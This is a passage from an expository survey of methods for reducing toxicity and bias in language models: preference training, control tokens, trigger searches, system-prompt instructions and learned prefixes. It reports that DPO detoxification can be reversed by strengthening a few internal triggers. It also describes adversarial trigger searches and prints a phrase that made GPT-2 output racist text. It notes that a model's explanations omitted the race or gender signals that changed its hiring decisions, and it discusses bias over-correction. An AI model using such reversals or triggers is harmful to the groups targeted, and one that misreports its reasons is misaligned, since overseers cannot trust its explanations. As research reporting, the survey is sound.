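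More training made the largest model less toxic. Doubling the number of documents lowered its toxicity probability to 41% and hardly changed perplexity. Making five passes over the data instead of three lowered toxicity probability to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and average task accuracy dropped from 64.6% to 58.8%, below that of the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model.

### Adding examples of what to avoid

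Imitating clean text does not show the model which words are bad. In the earlier example, the model continues "My boss is an" with "artist" (probability 0.63), "optimist" (0.23) or "idiot" (0.14). If the clean text contains "My boss is an optimist", a training step on this sentence raises the logit of "optimist" and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. It therefore lowers the logit of the harmless "artist" 4.5 times as much as that of "idiot".

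In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write text that scores highly, which makes toxic outputs less likely if the reward model gives them low scores. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, produced 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful.

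*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does without the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Each pair has one prompt, a good continuation and a bad one. The loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(good) / p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The developer chooses β, which determines how quickly the loss falls as the model moves away from the original.

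In this example, "optimist" is the good continuation, "idiot" is the bad one and β = 1. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A training step raises the logit of "optimist", lowers that of "idiot" by the same amount and leaves that of "artist" unchanged. Once the first two logits have each moved by 1, "optimist" has a probability of 0.48 and "idiot" 0.04. The logarithms are now 0.73 and −1.27, which differ by 2. Since σ(2) is 0.88, the loss has fallen to 0.13. With β = 0.1, the same change would only reduce the loss to 0.60, and training would push the model further.

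The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even if the good continuation becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the bad one falls by a larger factor. This is one way preference training can damage fluency.

Other methods fall in between. In *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) finetune on an ordinary corpus but penalize the model when its output distribution strays from one that satisfies a limit on toxicity. The limit applies to whole texts, so a helper model translates it into guidance for each token. Meng and colleagues report fewer inappropriate responses and competitive benchmark scores.

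### What preference training changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make a medium-sized GPT-2 less toxic and then looked for the cause of the improvement. They made 24,576 preference pairs without human labels, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred text in each pair was GPT-2's own most likely continuation, and the rejected text came from the same model, steered by a toxicity classifier to write toxic text. About 6,000 pairs were enough for training. On 1,199 prompts that provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3.

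Each layer of a language model adds stored vectors to a running internal state, adding more of a vector when the state more closely matches that vector's trigger. Lee and colleagues found stored vectors that make insults more likely, one of which promotes words such as "idiots", "stupid" and "smug". Subtracting a single toxic vector during generation lowered the average toxicity score to 0.305 without any training.

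DPO left these vectors in place and barely changed the model's weights. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted its internal state so that it matched the triggers less often. Lee and colleagues tested this explanation by making seven of the triggers ten times as strong. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above where it had started, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. At least in this small model from 2019, anyone with access to the weights could undo the reduction in toxicity by strengthening seven triggers.

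### Transfer to other languages

The pairs made by Lee and colleagues are in English, but they also reduce toxicity in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six multilingual models on them and tested the models with toxic prompts in 17 languages. These are three of the results:

| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
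|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |

These reductions are much larger than those from finetuning on clean text when the prompts were toxic, though the models, prompts and sampling settings differ. The models also became less fluent, and most of those with 7 or 8 billion parameters produced less varied outputs. BLOOM's scores on knowledge and reasoning tests in four languages changed by less than one point.

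The larger models improved less, but probably not because of their size. Li and colleagues retrained all the weights of the two smallest models, but to save computing power they retrained less than 2% of the trainable parameters in the others.

The transfer seems to work because the models store toxic concepts in a form that several languages share. Toxic prompts in different languages activate the same triggers, and English training weakens this activation in all of them. In mGPT, the improvement was smallest for Hindi, Korean and Czech, possibly because the model had seen less text in these languages and represents them less like English. By contrast, earlier studies cited by Li and colleagues found that training models to refuse harmful requests carries over poorly between languages.

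### Toxic text in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to leave some toxic text in the original training data, even if finetuning leaves toxic vectors in place. Researchers at DeepMind had tried keeping such text out in 2021. Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, adding text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%.

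More 4chan text made the base model more toxic, as one would expect. On RealToxicityPrompts, its score rose from 31 out of 100 without 4chan text to 46 with 10%. After further training, the order reversed:

| Share of 4chan text | After ordinary finetuning | After finetuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 16.0 |

After DPO, the loss on ordinary text was almost the same for the model trained on data with 10% 4chan text (2.73) as for the model trained without any (2.71). The finetuning used general instructions, and DPO used general preference pairs rather than pairs chosen for toxicity. This finetuning barely reduced toxicity in the model trained without 4chan text.

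The proposed explanation is that a model which rarely sees toxic text represents toxicity together with unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal states of the model trained with 4chan text.

This result comes from only one very small model and one extreme source of toxic text. The approach also helps only if someone does the later training, because a base model released without it would be more toxic. Li and colleagues advise finding the right share by experiment and do not recommend 25%.

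### Prejudice that preference training does not reach

Preference training lowers the probability of outputs that people recognise as bad, but some kinds of bias are hard to recognise in a single output. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for bias based on a writer's dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each with a version in Standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and none of the prompts mentioned race.

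All the models tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African-American English with negative traits and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see whether human feedback helps. When the prompts named African Americans openly, the average favourability of the top adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05, on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompts only contained the dialect, favourability did not change significantly (−1.15 to −1.03). The top adjectives for the open prompts went from "aggressive" and "loud" to "brilliant" and "passionate", while those for the dialect still included "lazy" and "dirty". This comparison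 cannot isolate the effect of feedback, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods, including DPO, and measured the traits it associated with each dialect before and after. Unlike in Hofmann and colleagues' results, the base model linked both very flattering and very unflattering traits to African-American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. None of the methods changed that pattern much, and DPO had little effect on Mistral 7B either. Ordinary finetuning before DPO made the associations even harder to change. The preference data covered helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so it did little to train the model to treat the dialects alike, but translating the data into African-American English did not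 solve the problem either.

The feedback may itself be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predict human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African-American English, and often score these texts lower than their counterparts in mainstream English. Training with such a reward model could teach a language model to avoid the dialect.

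In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that preference training and similar steps can increase hidden bias. They compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 70B. Agreement with openly racist statements fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the instruct model. But when the models had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of answers that gave "black" the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (an even split would be 50%). They suggest that the instruct model reads "black" as a colour in such prompts, so it does not apply whatever it has learned about avoiding racism.

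That explanation also weakens the finding, since associating a colour with guilt or weapons isn't clearly racial bias. When the prompts instead used names typical of Black and white Americans, the instruct model's figure was 38.5%, meaning it paired the negative word with the Black name less than half the time. Making the model represent the words as racial did help, though. When Sun and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter version's internal states for "black" and "white" with states from a prompt about race, the figure fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

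Newer models still show dialect prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same pairs of tweets on twelve traits from 1 to 5. Shown one tweet at a time, the models rated those in African-American English lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones, mostly by small to moderate amounts. The gaps grew when the models were shown both tweets in a pair together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

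Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the gaps further. This may be compatible with the earlier finding that open prejudice had faded, although Kondapally and colleagues present the two as contradictory. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, whereas the newer prompts name a dialect, and models may have learned to be careful only about racial groups. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same effect in a setting without American racial categories. Every model they tested was biased against speakers of dialects such as Bavarian, and naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did.

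Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the prejudice by finetuning, using an approach similar to swapping "he" and "she". They trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the ratings it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, the gap shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. The paper lists intelligence and articulation among the improved traits in one place and among the worsened traits in another. When the model compared the two versions directly, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

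## Control tokens, trigger phrases and written instructions

The second family of methods steers a model with a control prefix. The prefix may be a label the model saw in training, a string of tokens a search program found, or an ordinary instruction.

### Labels in the training text

To train a *control token*, a developer labels each training text, for example as "clean" or "toxic", puts the label before the text and finetunes the model with the ordinary next-token loss. When generating text, the developer puts "clean" before every prompt. The label has to come first because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it.

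Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters, from scratch on 140 gigabytes of labelled text. Most labels named the text's source. Given the label for horror stories and the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene of screaming and sobbing. With the label for product reviews, it continued the same prompt with "is a tool and this one does the job well".

The loss is the usual one with the label *c* added to the context:

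loss = −(ln p(x₁ | c) + ln p(x₂ | c, x₁) + … )

It is lowest when the model gives each word the share that the word has among training texts with the same label and the same context. Bayes' rule shows how far this can move a probability:

p(word | label, context) = p(word | context) × p(label | context, word) / p(label | context)

Suppose that "idiot" follows "My boss is an" in 14% of the training texts and that the labels are always right. No text with "idiot" is then labelled "clean", so the probability of "idiot" after the "clean" label should fall to about zero. If 20% of the labels are wrong, 20% of the texts with "idiot" are labelled "clean", compared with 71.6% of all texts, and the probability becomes 0.14 × 0.2 / 0.716, or about 4%. If 40% are wrong, the probability is about 10%. If the labels are random, texts with "idiot" are as likely to be labelled "clean" as any others, so the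 probability stays at 14%, however long the training lasts.

Translation researchers used such labels before CTRL, at first to control politeness. Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, used them for gender. "I am happy" doesn't show the speaker's gender, but the French translation is "je suis heureux" for a man and "je suis heureuse" for a woman. The researchers put a tag such as "FEMALE" before each English sentence in speeches from the European Parliament, about two thirds of them by men. BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, rose from 37.8 to 39.3 for French. It didn't rise for Spanish, which also marks the speaker's gender, and it fell slightly for Finnish, which doesn't.

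Part of the French gain came from word choice. Men in the speeches used "crois", a confident "I believe", more than women did, and Vanmassenhove and colleagues suspect that the tagged system picked up such habits. A model learns whatever patterns occur with a label, so a tag meant to fix the grammar could make women sound less certain. A single tag per sentence also can't set the gender of two people separately, as *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It* (2020) points out.

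*Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) tests weak labels in dialogue, using a classifier to label 250,000 Reddit comments by the gender of the person discussed, the speaker and the person addressed. The researchers trained a separate model on each kind of label. Labels for the person discussed worked well, with masculine words making up 20% of the gendered words after the feminine token and 92% after the masculine one. For speaker labels, the figures were 51% and 72%.

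The classifier was less reliable for speakers than for topics, averaging 55–59% accuracy on three dialogue datasets compared with 77% for topics on Wikipedia. Even perfect speaker labels might not have helped much, because women also talk about men, and in one of the dialogue datasets fewer than half of the gendered words in women's lines were feminine. The speaker token did change the style in a rather stereotyped way. The feminine token produced "Awwww, that sounds wonderful" and the masculine one produced "You can do it bro!"

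### Teaching a chatbot to treat people alike

Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, used control tokens to counter a bias that a list of insults would not catch. When someone told Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2.0 that she was a woman who is hard of hearing, it replied that it was sorry to hear that. To look for such biases, the researchers built HolisticBias, a dataset of about 460,000 prompts that combine nearly 600 descriptions of people with 26 sentence templates.

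A second model estimates the probability that a reply has each of 217 styles, such as sympathetic, curious or envious. The bias measure, *Full Gen Bias*, is the variance across descriptions of each style's average probability, summed over styles and averaged over templates. It is zero if the chatbot answers everyone in the same mix of styles.

The same probabilities supply the labels. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with two replies to people who call themselves "poly" (polyamorous):

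| | Sympathetic | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| Average reply to all descriptions | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Average reply to "poly" | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| "That's cool. I'm not sure what that means though…" | 0.4% | 5.3% |
| "That's awesome! I'm not sure if I could handle that…" | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Replies to "poly" differ from the overall average by −0.6 points in sympathy and +1.5 in confusion. The first reply differs from that average by −2.0 and +4.4. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives (−2.0 × −0.6) + (4.4 × 1.5) = 7.8. The second reply gives −2.3. A high sum means the reply departs from the average in the way typical for this group. If the sum over all 217 styles exceeds a threshold, the reply gets the label "bias", and otherwise "no_bias". The label goes at the end of the context, just before the reply. After finetuning, the developer asks for "no_bias" replies.

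Full Gen Bias fell by 24% in the roughly 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot, from 8.89 to 6.74 (in thousandths), and by 13% in Microsoft's DialoGPT, from 3.04 to 2.66. The labels caused the drop, not the additional training. When Smith and colleagues finetuned BlenderBot on the same kind of replies without labels, its bias rose to 10.82.

For the disability terms with the most one-sided replies, the share of replies containing "I'm sorry to hear" fell from 30% to 19%. But the method counts every difference in style as bias, even appropriate ones. Some of the largest drops in sympathy were for people who were widowed or had a traumatic brain injury. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions may deserve a particular kind of response.

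The tuned BlenderBot also repeated the prompt word for word more often, in 20.0% of replies, up from 17.3%. For prompts that began "I hate" and named people who are deaf, the share of exact copies rose from 25% to 100%. Copying can make the score look better because the researchers replaced each description with "left-handed" before scoring the style, so a chatbot that copied every prompt would score close to zero. The overall rise in copying is too small to explain most of the 24% improvement, but it also affected other results. Variation in hateful style increased, and the share of replies that a classifier labeled offensive rose from 13.0% to 14.2%. Human raters had no significant preference between the tuned and original versions of either model.

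### Searching for a trigger phrase

A developer can steer a model without retraining it by searching for a string of tokens that has the desired effect when placed before the prompt. For bias, developers have often measured success by *regard*, which Sheng, Chang and colleagues introduced in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019). Regard is how favourably a text leads people to see the person or group it describes, whereas sentiment is the text's overall tone. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has a positive tone but gives XYZ negative regard.

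Annotators rated the regard of 302 generated sentences. A classifier trained on 212 of them got just under 80% right on only 30 test sentences. Using this classifier, the researchers found that GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than white people and about gay people than straight people. It also wrote more negatively about women when the prompt concerned jobs, and about men when the prompt concerned their reputation.

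Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, then searched for phrases that would reduce these differences. They adapted a method that other researchers had used to make GPT-2 produce racist text:

1. Start with a meaningless phrase, "the the the the the the", and put it before prompts such as "The woman was described as".
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which estimates how much each possible replacement for a token would improve it. This avoids running the model on every token in the vocabulary.
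3. Test promising replacements, keep the best, and move on to the next position.
4. Stop when no replacement helps.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and a search takes one to two hours on a single graphics card. Write F(r, g) for the total log-probability that the model gives to sample texts of regard r when they follow the trigger and a prompt about group g. With equal weights, the objective for groups A and B is to maximise

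F(positive, A) + F(neutral, A) + F(positive, B) + F(neutral, B) − F(negative, A) − F(negative, B)

The search makes text about both A and B more favourable without comparing the two groups, so the difference between them may or may not shrink.

For small GPT-2, trigger phrases narrowed the gap in negative regard for all three pairs of groups, and human raters found the text as grammatical as before. The researchers then searched for a new trigger for DialoGPT, using questions such as "What was Shanice known for?" On a scale from −1 to 1, this trigger raised average regard from 0.30 to 0.53 for names common among Black Americans and from 0.37 to 0.52 for names common among white Americans. For names not used in the search, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

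These figures don't measure the quality of the replies. One trigger, "MITkjRole Advent agile pace", changed DialoGPT's answer about Shanice from "Fighting people?" to a statement that she was a professor at MIT. A GPT-2 trigger that began with the camera brand "Leica" and contained "natureconservancy" led to text about photography and nature for both racial groups. These triggers seem to work partly by changing the subject to one the model writes about positively, which is of little use to someone who wanted an answer.

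The phrases are unreadable because the search can put any token in any position, and GPT-2's tokens include fragments of words. They are also fitted to one model's probabilities, so there is no particular reason to expect them to work on another model, or on the same model after an update. Reversing some of the signs in the search objective produces phrases that increase bias. One of these, "Ministers UNESCO lang stressed MemorTIT", made GPT-2 describe Black people as terrorists and criminals, and white people as diplomats.

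### Why asking a base model did not work

Telling a base model not to be rude is a simpler approach, but it often failed. Keskar and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a prompt could provide only "a rough guide or starting point" for the text. One of Wang and colleagues' handwritten prompts had the opposite of its intended effect.

A base model predicts what comes next in a document. An instruction is part of that document, and the model's training doesn't reward following it. On the web, a request not to be rude may well appear in a thread where people are being rude, so putting one in a prompt could make insults more likely. The instruction also contains the word "rude", and the trigger experiments show that words in a prefix easily bring related words into the output. Some decoding methods use this effect by deliberately prompting for toxic text and subtracting the resulting predictions.

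*Instruction tuning* makes a model more likely to follow an instruction with a response that complies. Developers finetune the model on many instructions paired with such responses, and usually add preference training. This is similar to training with control tokens, with the instruction in place of the label, except that the model also learns to follow instructions it has not seen. Consistent with this, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 when told to be respectful.

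### Asking current chat models to be fair

Operators usually put such requests in the *system prompt*, a standing instruction that precedes the user's messages. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested the sentence "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" there. The study asked nine chat models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, what starting salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect. The prompts differed only in one detail, such as caste, religion, gender or disability. The gap between two answers is their difference as a percentage of their average, so salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees are 20% apart.

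In English, the sentence reduced the average gap for seven of the nine models. The gap fell most for the Indian model Sarvam 105B, from 46.8% to 34.9%, which is still very large. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed, and GLM 5.1 got worse, both in English and in the mix of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

Part of Sarvam's gap comes from erratic answers rather than prejudice. When Nair and colleagues reworded the questions, the model's ranking of the groups changed almost completely. The average gap includes both these erratic answers and consistent discrimination, so the instruction may only have made the numbers steadier.

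Instructions also work better in simple tests than in realistic ones. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview, using résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of principles. In a simple set-up, these instructions brought the measured bias close to zero.

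Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt, and kept the instructions. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6–9%. Having the models write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of race or gender changed, and its explanations never mentioned either. Editing the models' internal states gave more reliable results.

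*Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that no prompting strategy worked consistently across models. The best-performing prompt in one comparison cut a model's average bias score from 28.2 to 18.0, but the model's accuracy in identifying whom a sentence referred to fell from 93% to 77%. In another model, the same prompt lowered the bias score from 27.8 to 16.4 and slightly improved accuracy. A prompt that asked the first model to correct itself raised its bias score to 32.3.

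Where information appears in the prompt also matters. According to *Position is Power* (2025), models, especially larger ones, show more bias when a person's demographic group appears in the system prompt than when it appears in the user's message. An operator who describes users in the system prompt so that the model will treat them considerately may therefore make its responses more biased. Naming a tweet's dialect backfired similarly in Kondapally and colleagues' experiments.

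### Over-correction

An instruction to avoid bias can also lead a model to treat facts as bias. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (2025), which develops a method for automatically finding readable anti-bias prefixes, tells its judge model not to penalize a response for stating the fact that men have a shorter average lifespan than women.

In hiring, language models are now often biased against the traditionally favoured groups. Every gap that Karvonen and Marks found when using realistic details favoured Black applicants over white applicants or women over men. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself was responsible, but removing it made little difference. Their main comparisons always included an anti-bias instruction, so those comparisons can't show whether the instruction contributed. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar results for models including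 GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every racial or ethnic bias it detected favoured the minority candidate, and no gender bias favoured men. It suggests that safety training may have overcorrected, but notes that a clean test would need a base model and its finetuned version with otherwise identical training data.

Even if safety training has overcorrected for bias in some cases, models can still favor male characters. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) had six leading models write stories about animals such as a bear or a mouse, without any instruction about fairness. In 57% of the stories, the models called the animal "it" or avoided pronouns. When they chose a gender, it was mostly male, and they were six times less likely than human writers to write a female character. Telling such a model to be neutral might only increase the share of stories without a gender and leave the preference for males unchanged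 in the rest.

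## Learned prefixes

Unlike a trigger phrase, which can only contain tokens from the model's vocabulary, a *learned prefix* consists of vectors that correspond to no word. The developer attaches these vectors and adjusts them gradually, as in ordinary training. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the version that later work on toxicity and bias builds on.

### How prefix tuning works

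A prefix acts through *attention*, the step in which earlier tokens influence later ones. In each layer of the model, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The layer compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier tokens, and turns the matches into weights:

weight of position j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / (sum of exp(q · k_i / √d) over all positions i)

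Here q is the query, k_j is the key at position j and d is the dimension of these vectors. The output is the average of the values, using these weights.

In prefix tuning, the developer adds a few positions before the text and gives each one a trained key and value in every layer. The text's tokens attend to these positions as if they were earlier words. The added positions need no queries because the model never computes an internal state for them, as *Probing via Prompting* (2022) explains.

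Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the model on a training text with the prefix attached and compute the ordinary next-token loss.
2. Trace the loss back through the layers to find how each number in the prefix affects it (the gradient).
3. Adjust the prefix and leave the model's weights as they are.

The second step still passes through the whole model, so training a prefix is only somewhat faster than full finetuning. In Li and Liang's experiments, one epoch on 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for full finetuning.

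Training the keys and values directly was unstable and gave slightly worse results. Li and Liang therefore trained a smaller matrix, with 512 or 800 numbers per position, together with a neural network that expands each row into the keys and values for all layers. This is called *reparameterisation*. After training, the developer saves the expanded prefix and deletes the network.

The saved prefix is small. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a prefix of ten positions, with a key and a value for each position in every layer, has 10 × 24 × 1,024 × 2 = 491,520 numbers. That is about 0.14% of the model's 355 million parameters. At two bytes per number, the prefix takes up about 1 megabyte, while a finetuned copy of the model takes up 710 megabytes. An operator can keep many prefixes for one model and process requests with different prefixes in the same batch.

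Li and Liang tested prefixes on tasks unrelated to toxicity. When GPT-2 turned tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, it scored 69.7 BLEU with a learned prefix and 68.2 with full finetuning. With only 50 to 500 training examples, prefixes beat finetuning by 2.9 points on average. Prefixes did slightly worse than finetuning at summarising news articles.

### Prompt tuning, adapters and low-rank updates

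*Prompt tuning* trains vectors only at the model's input, where they take the place of word vectors. The layers then compute keys and values from them as usual. Ten positions in GPT-2 medium require only 10,240 trained numbers. In Li and Liang's restaurant test, prompt tuning scored 62.2, well below the full prefix, and doubling its length did not help. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, studied it on Google's T5 models of increasing size and came much closer to the performance of full finetuning.

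*Adapters* are small networks inserted between the layers. Each compresses a token's internal state into a few numbers, expands them again and adds the result to the state. A *low-rank update* (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices. In GPT-2 medium, the ten-position prefix has about as many trained parameters as there would be in either one adapter per layer that compresses the state into ten numbers or a rank-10 update to one 1,024 × 1,024 matrix per layer.

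Even with the same number of trained parameters, the methods differ in what they can do. Adapters and low-rank updates change the computation applied to every token, while a prefix only adds vectors for the model's existing attention layers to use.

### Training a toxic and a non-toxic prefix together

The obvious way to detoxify a model with a prefix is to train the prefix on clean text. This has the same weakness as finetuning on clean text, since imitation does not show which words to avoid. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, addressed this by training two prefixes for GPT-2 medium at once, one for toxic and one for non-toxic text. The training data were online comments that people had labelled. For a comment x with label y, the loss is

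loss = 0.8 × (−ln p(x | prefix y)) + 0.2 × (−ln [p(x | prefix y) / (p(x | toxic prefix) + p(x | non-toxic prefix))])

The first term is the ordinary language modelling loss. The second, the *discriminative loss*, is small if the comment is much more likely with the matching prefix than with the other one.

Suppose a comment labelled toxic ends in "idiot", and the toxic and non-toxic prefixes give everything before that word the same probability. If both give "idiot" a probability of 0.14, the toxic prefix accounts for half of the total, and the discriminative loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.30 with the toxic prefix and 0.02 with the non-toxic one, the toxic prefix accounts for 94% of the total, and the loss falls to 0.06. The non-toxic prefix therefore also learns from toxic comments, which it would not do with the first term alone. After training, the operator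 attaches only the non-toxic prefix.

Qian and colleagues tested learned prefixes on 203 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that were not toxic themselves but tended to provoke toxic text. They compared the prefixes with two decoding methods, PPLM and GeDi. PPLM uses a classifier to change the model's internal state at every token, and GeDi uses a second language model to reweight the next-token probabilities.

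| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 57.4% | 37.2 | 0.51 |
| With "This is a non-toxic comment:" before the prompt | 62.3% | 39.0 | – |
| Prefix without the discriminative loss | 51.7% | 78.7 | – |
| Contrastive prefix | 21.7% | 85.3 | 0.64 |
| PPLM | 30.0% | 148.5 | 11.21 |
| GeDi | 20.5% | 166.0 | 0.96 |

The contrastive prefix was about as effective as GeDi, with half the perplexity and two thirds of the running time. Qian and colleagues argue that ordinary prefix tuning cannot teach a model to avoid a word in some contexts but not others. But the two kinds of prefix in the table have the same form and size, so the ordinary one had enough capacity and lacked only a suitable training signal.

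Perplexity more than doubled, so the text became much less fluent by this measure. Most of the increase also occurred without the discriminative loss, so it probably comes from imitating online comments, which read differently from GPT-2's usual output. Human raters compared the methods for sentiment and topic but not for detoxification, and there was no comparison with full finetuning.

A few labelled comments are enough to train a prefix. With 24 comments of each kind, toxicity was 18.8% and perplexity was 95.3. With 1,000 of each, toxicity rose to 31.1% and perplexity fell to 69.2. More data should not make a prefix less effective, so the two settings probably balanced toxicity and fluency differently. In another version, a program sorted unlabelled comments into two groups while training a prefix for each, and the researchers checked afterwards which prefix was toxic. This version gave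 the lowest toxicity of all, 17.6%, with a perplexity of 100.

### Prefixes trained for fairness

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained prefixes, prompts and adapters on counterfactually augmented Wikipedia text, using BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They used the same two stereotype benchmarks as Meade and colleagues, on which 50 is ideal, and averaged five runs. These are the gender results for GPT-2:

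| Method | Numbers trained | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.9 | 62.7 | 29.7 |
| Full finetuning | 124 million | 55.9 | 61.9 | 81.8 |
| Prefix, 16 positions | 294,912 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 31.4 |
| Prompt, 16 positions | 12,288 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 30.6 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 35.3 |

Adapters reduced gender bias the most on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, for BERT as well as GPT-2. On GPT-2, the prefix did about as well as the prompt, despite having 24 times as many parameters, and all the improvements on StereoSet were small. On BERT, the prompt did not improve the CrowS-Pairs score.

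Full finetuning is probably better than this comparison suggests. Its perplexity rose from 30 to 82, but when Meade and colleagues finetuned the same model on similar text, perplexity rose only from 30 to 35. Xie and Lukasiewicz may have trained the full model too hard, which would explain part of its poor result.

For race and religion, Xie and Lukasiewicz tried prefixes of up to 384 positions because 16 had too little effect, but the results were still poor. Both prefixes and prompts made BERT more stereotyped on the religion examples in CrowS-Pairs, raising its score from 62.9 to 72.8 with a prefix and to 83.1 with a prompt. Self-Debias, the decoding method that needs no training, did better overall. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the poor results to the word lists, which are shorter for race and religion and contain more ambiguous words.

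The models kept most of their factual knowledge after debiasing for gender. When completing factual statements, GPT-2 with the prefix had the right answer among its top ten guesses slightly more often than before on all four datasets, perhaps because Wikipedia contains many facts. BERT lost some knowledge. Its largest drop with the prefix was from 28.7% to 22.5%, and full finetuning lowered its score even more on that dataset.

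Wang and Demberg (2024), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Stereotypical Bias in Language Models*, got much larger improvements from a ten-position prefix by changing what they trained it to do. They took 13,995 pairs of news sentences that differed only in gendered words, and combined four losses:

- The ordinary language modelling loss on both versions.
- A penalty if stereotyped words such as "programmer" have different probabilities after the male and female versions of the same text.
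- A penalty if the two words in a pair such as "he" and "she" have different probabilities. It applies only where a stereotyped word has already appeared and no gendered word has, so the model can still prefer "actress" after "the little girl is actually a famous".
- A penalty if one whole sentence in a pair is more likely than the other.

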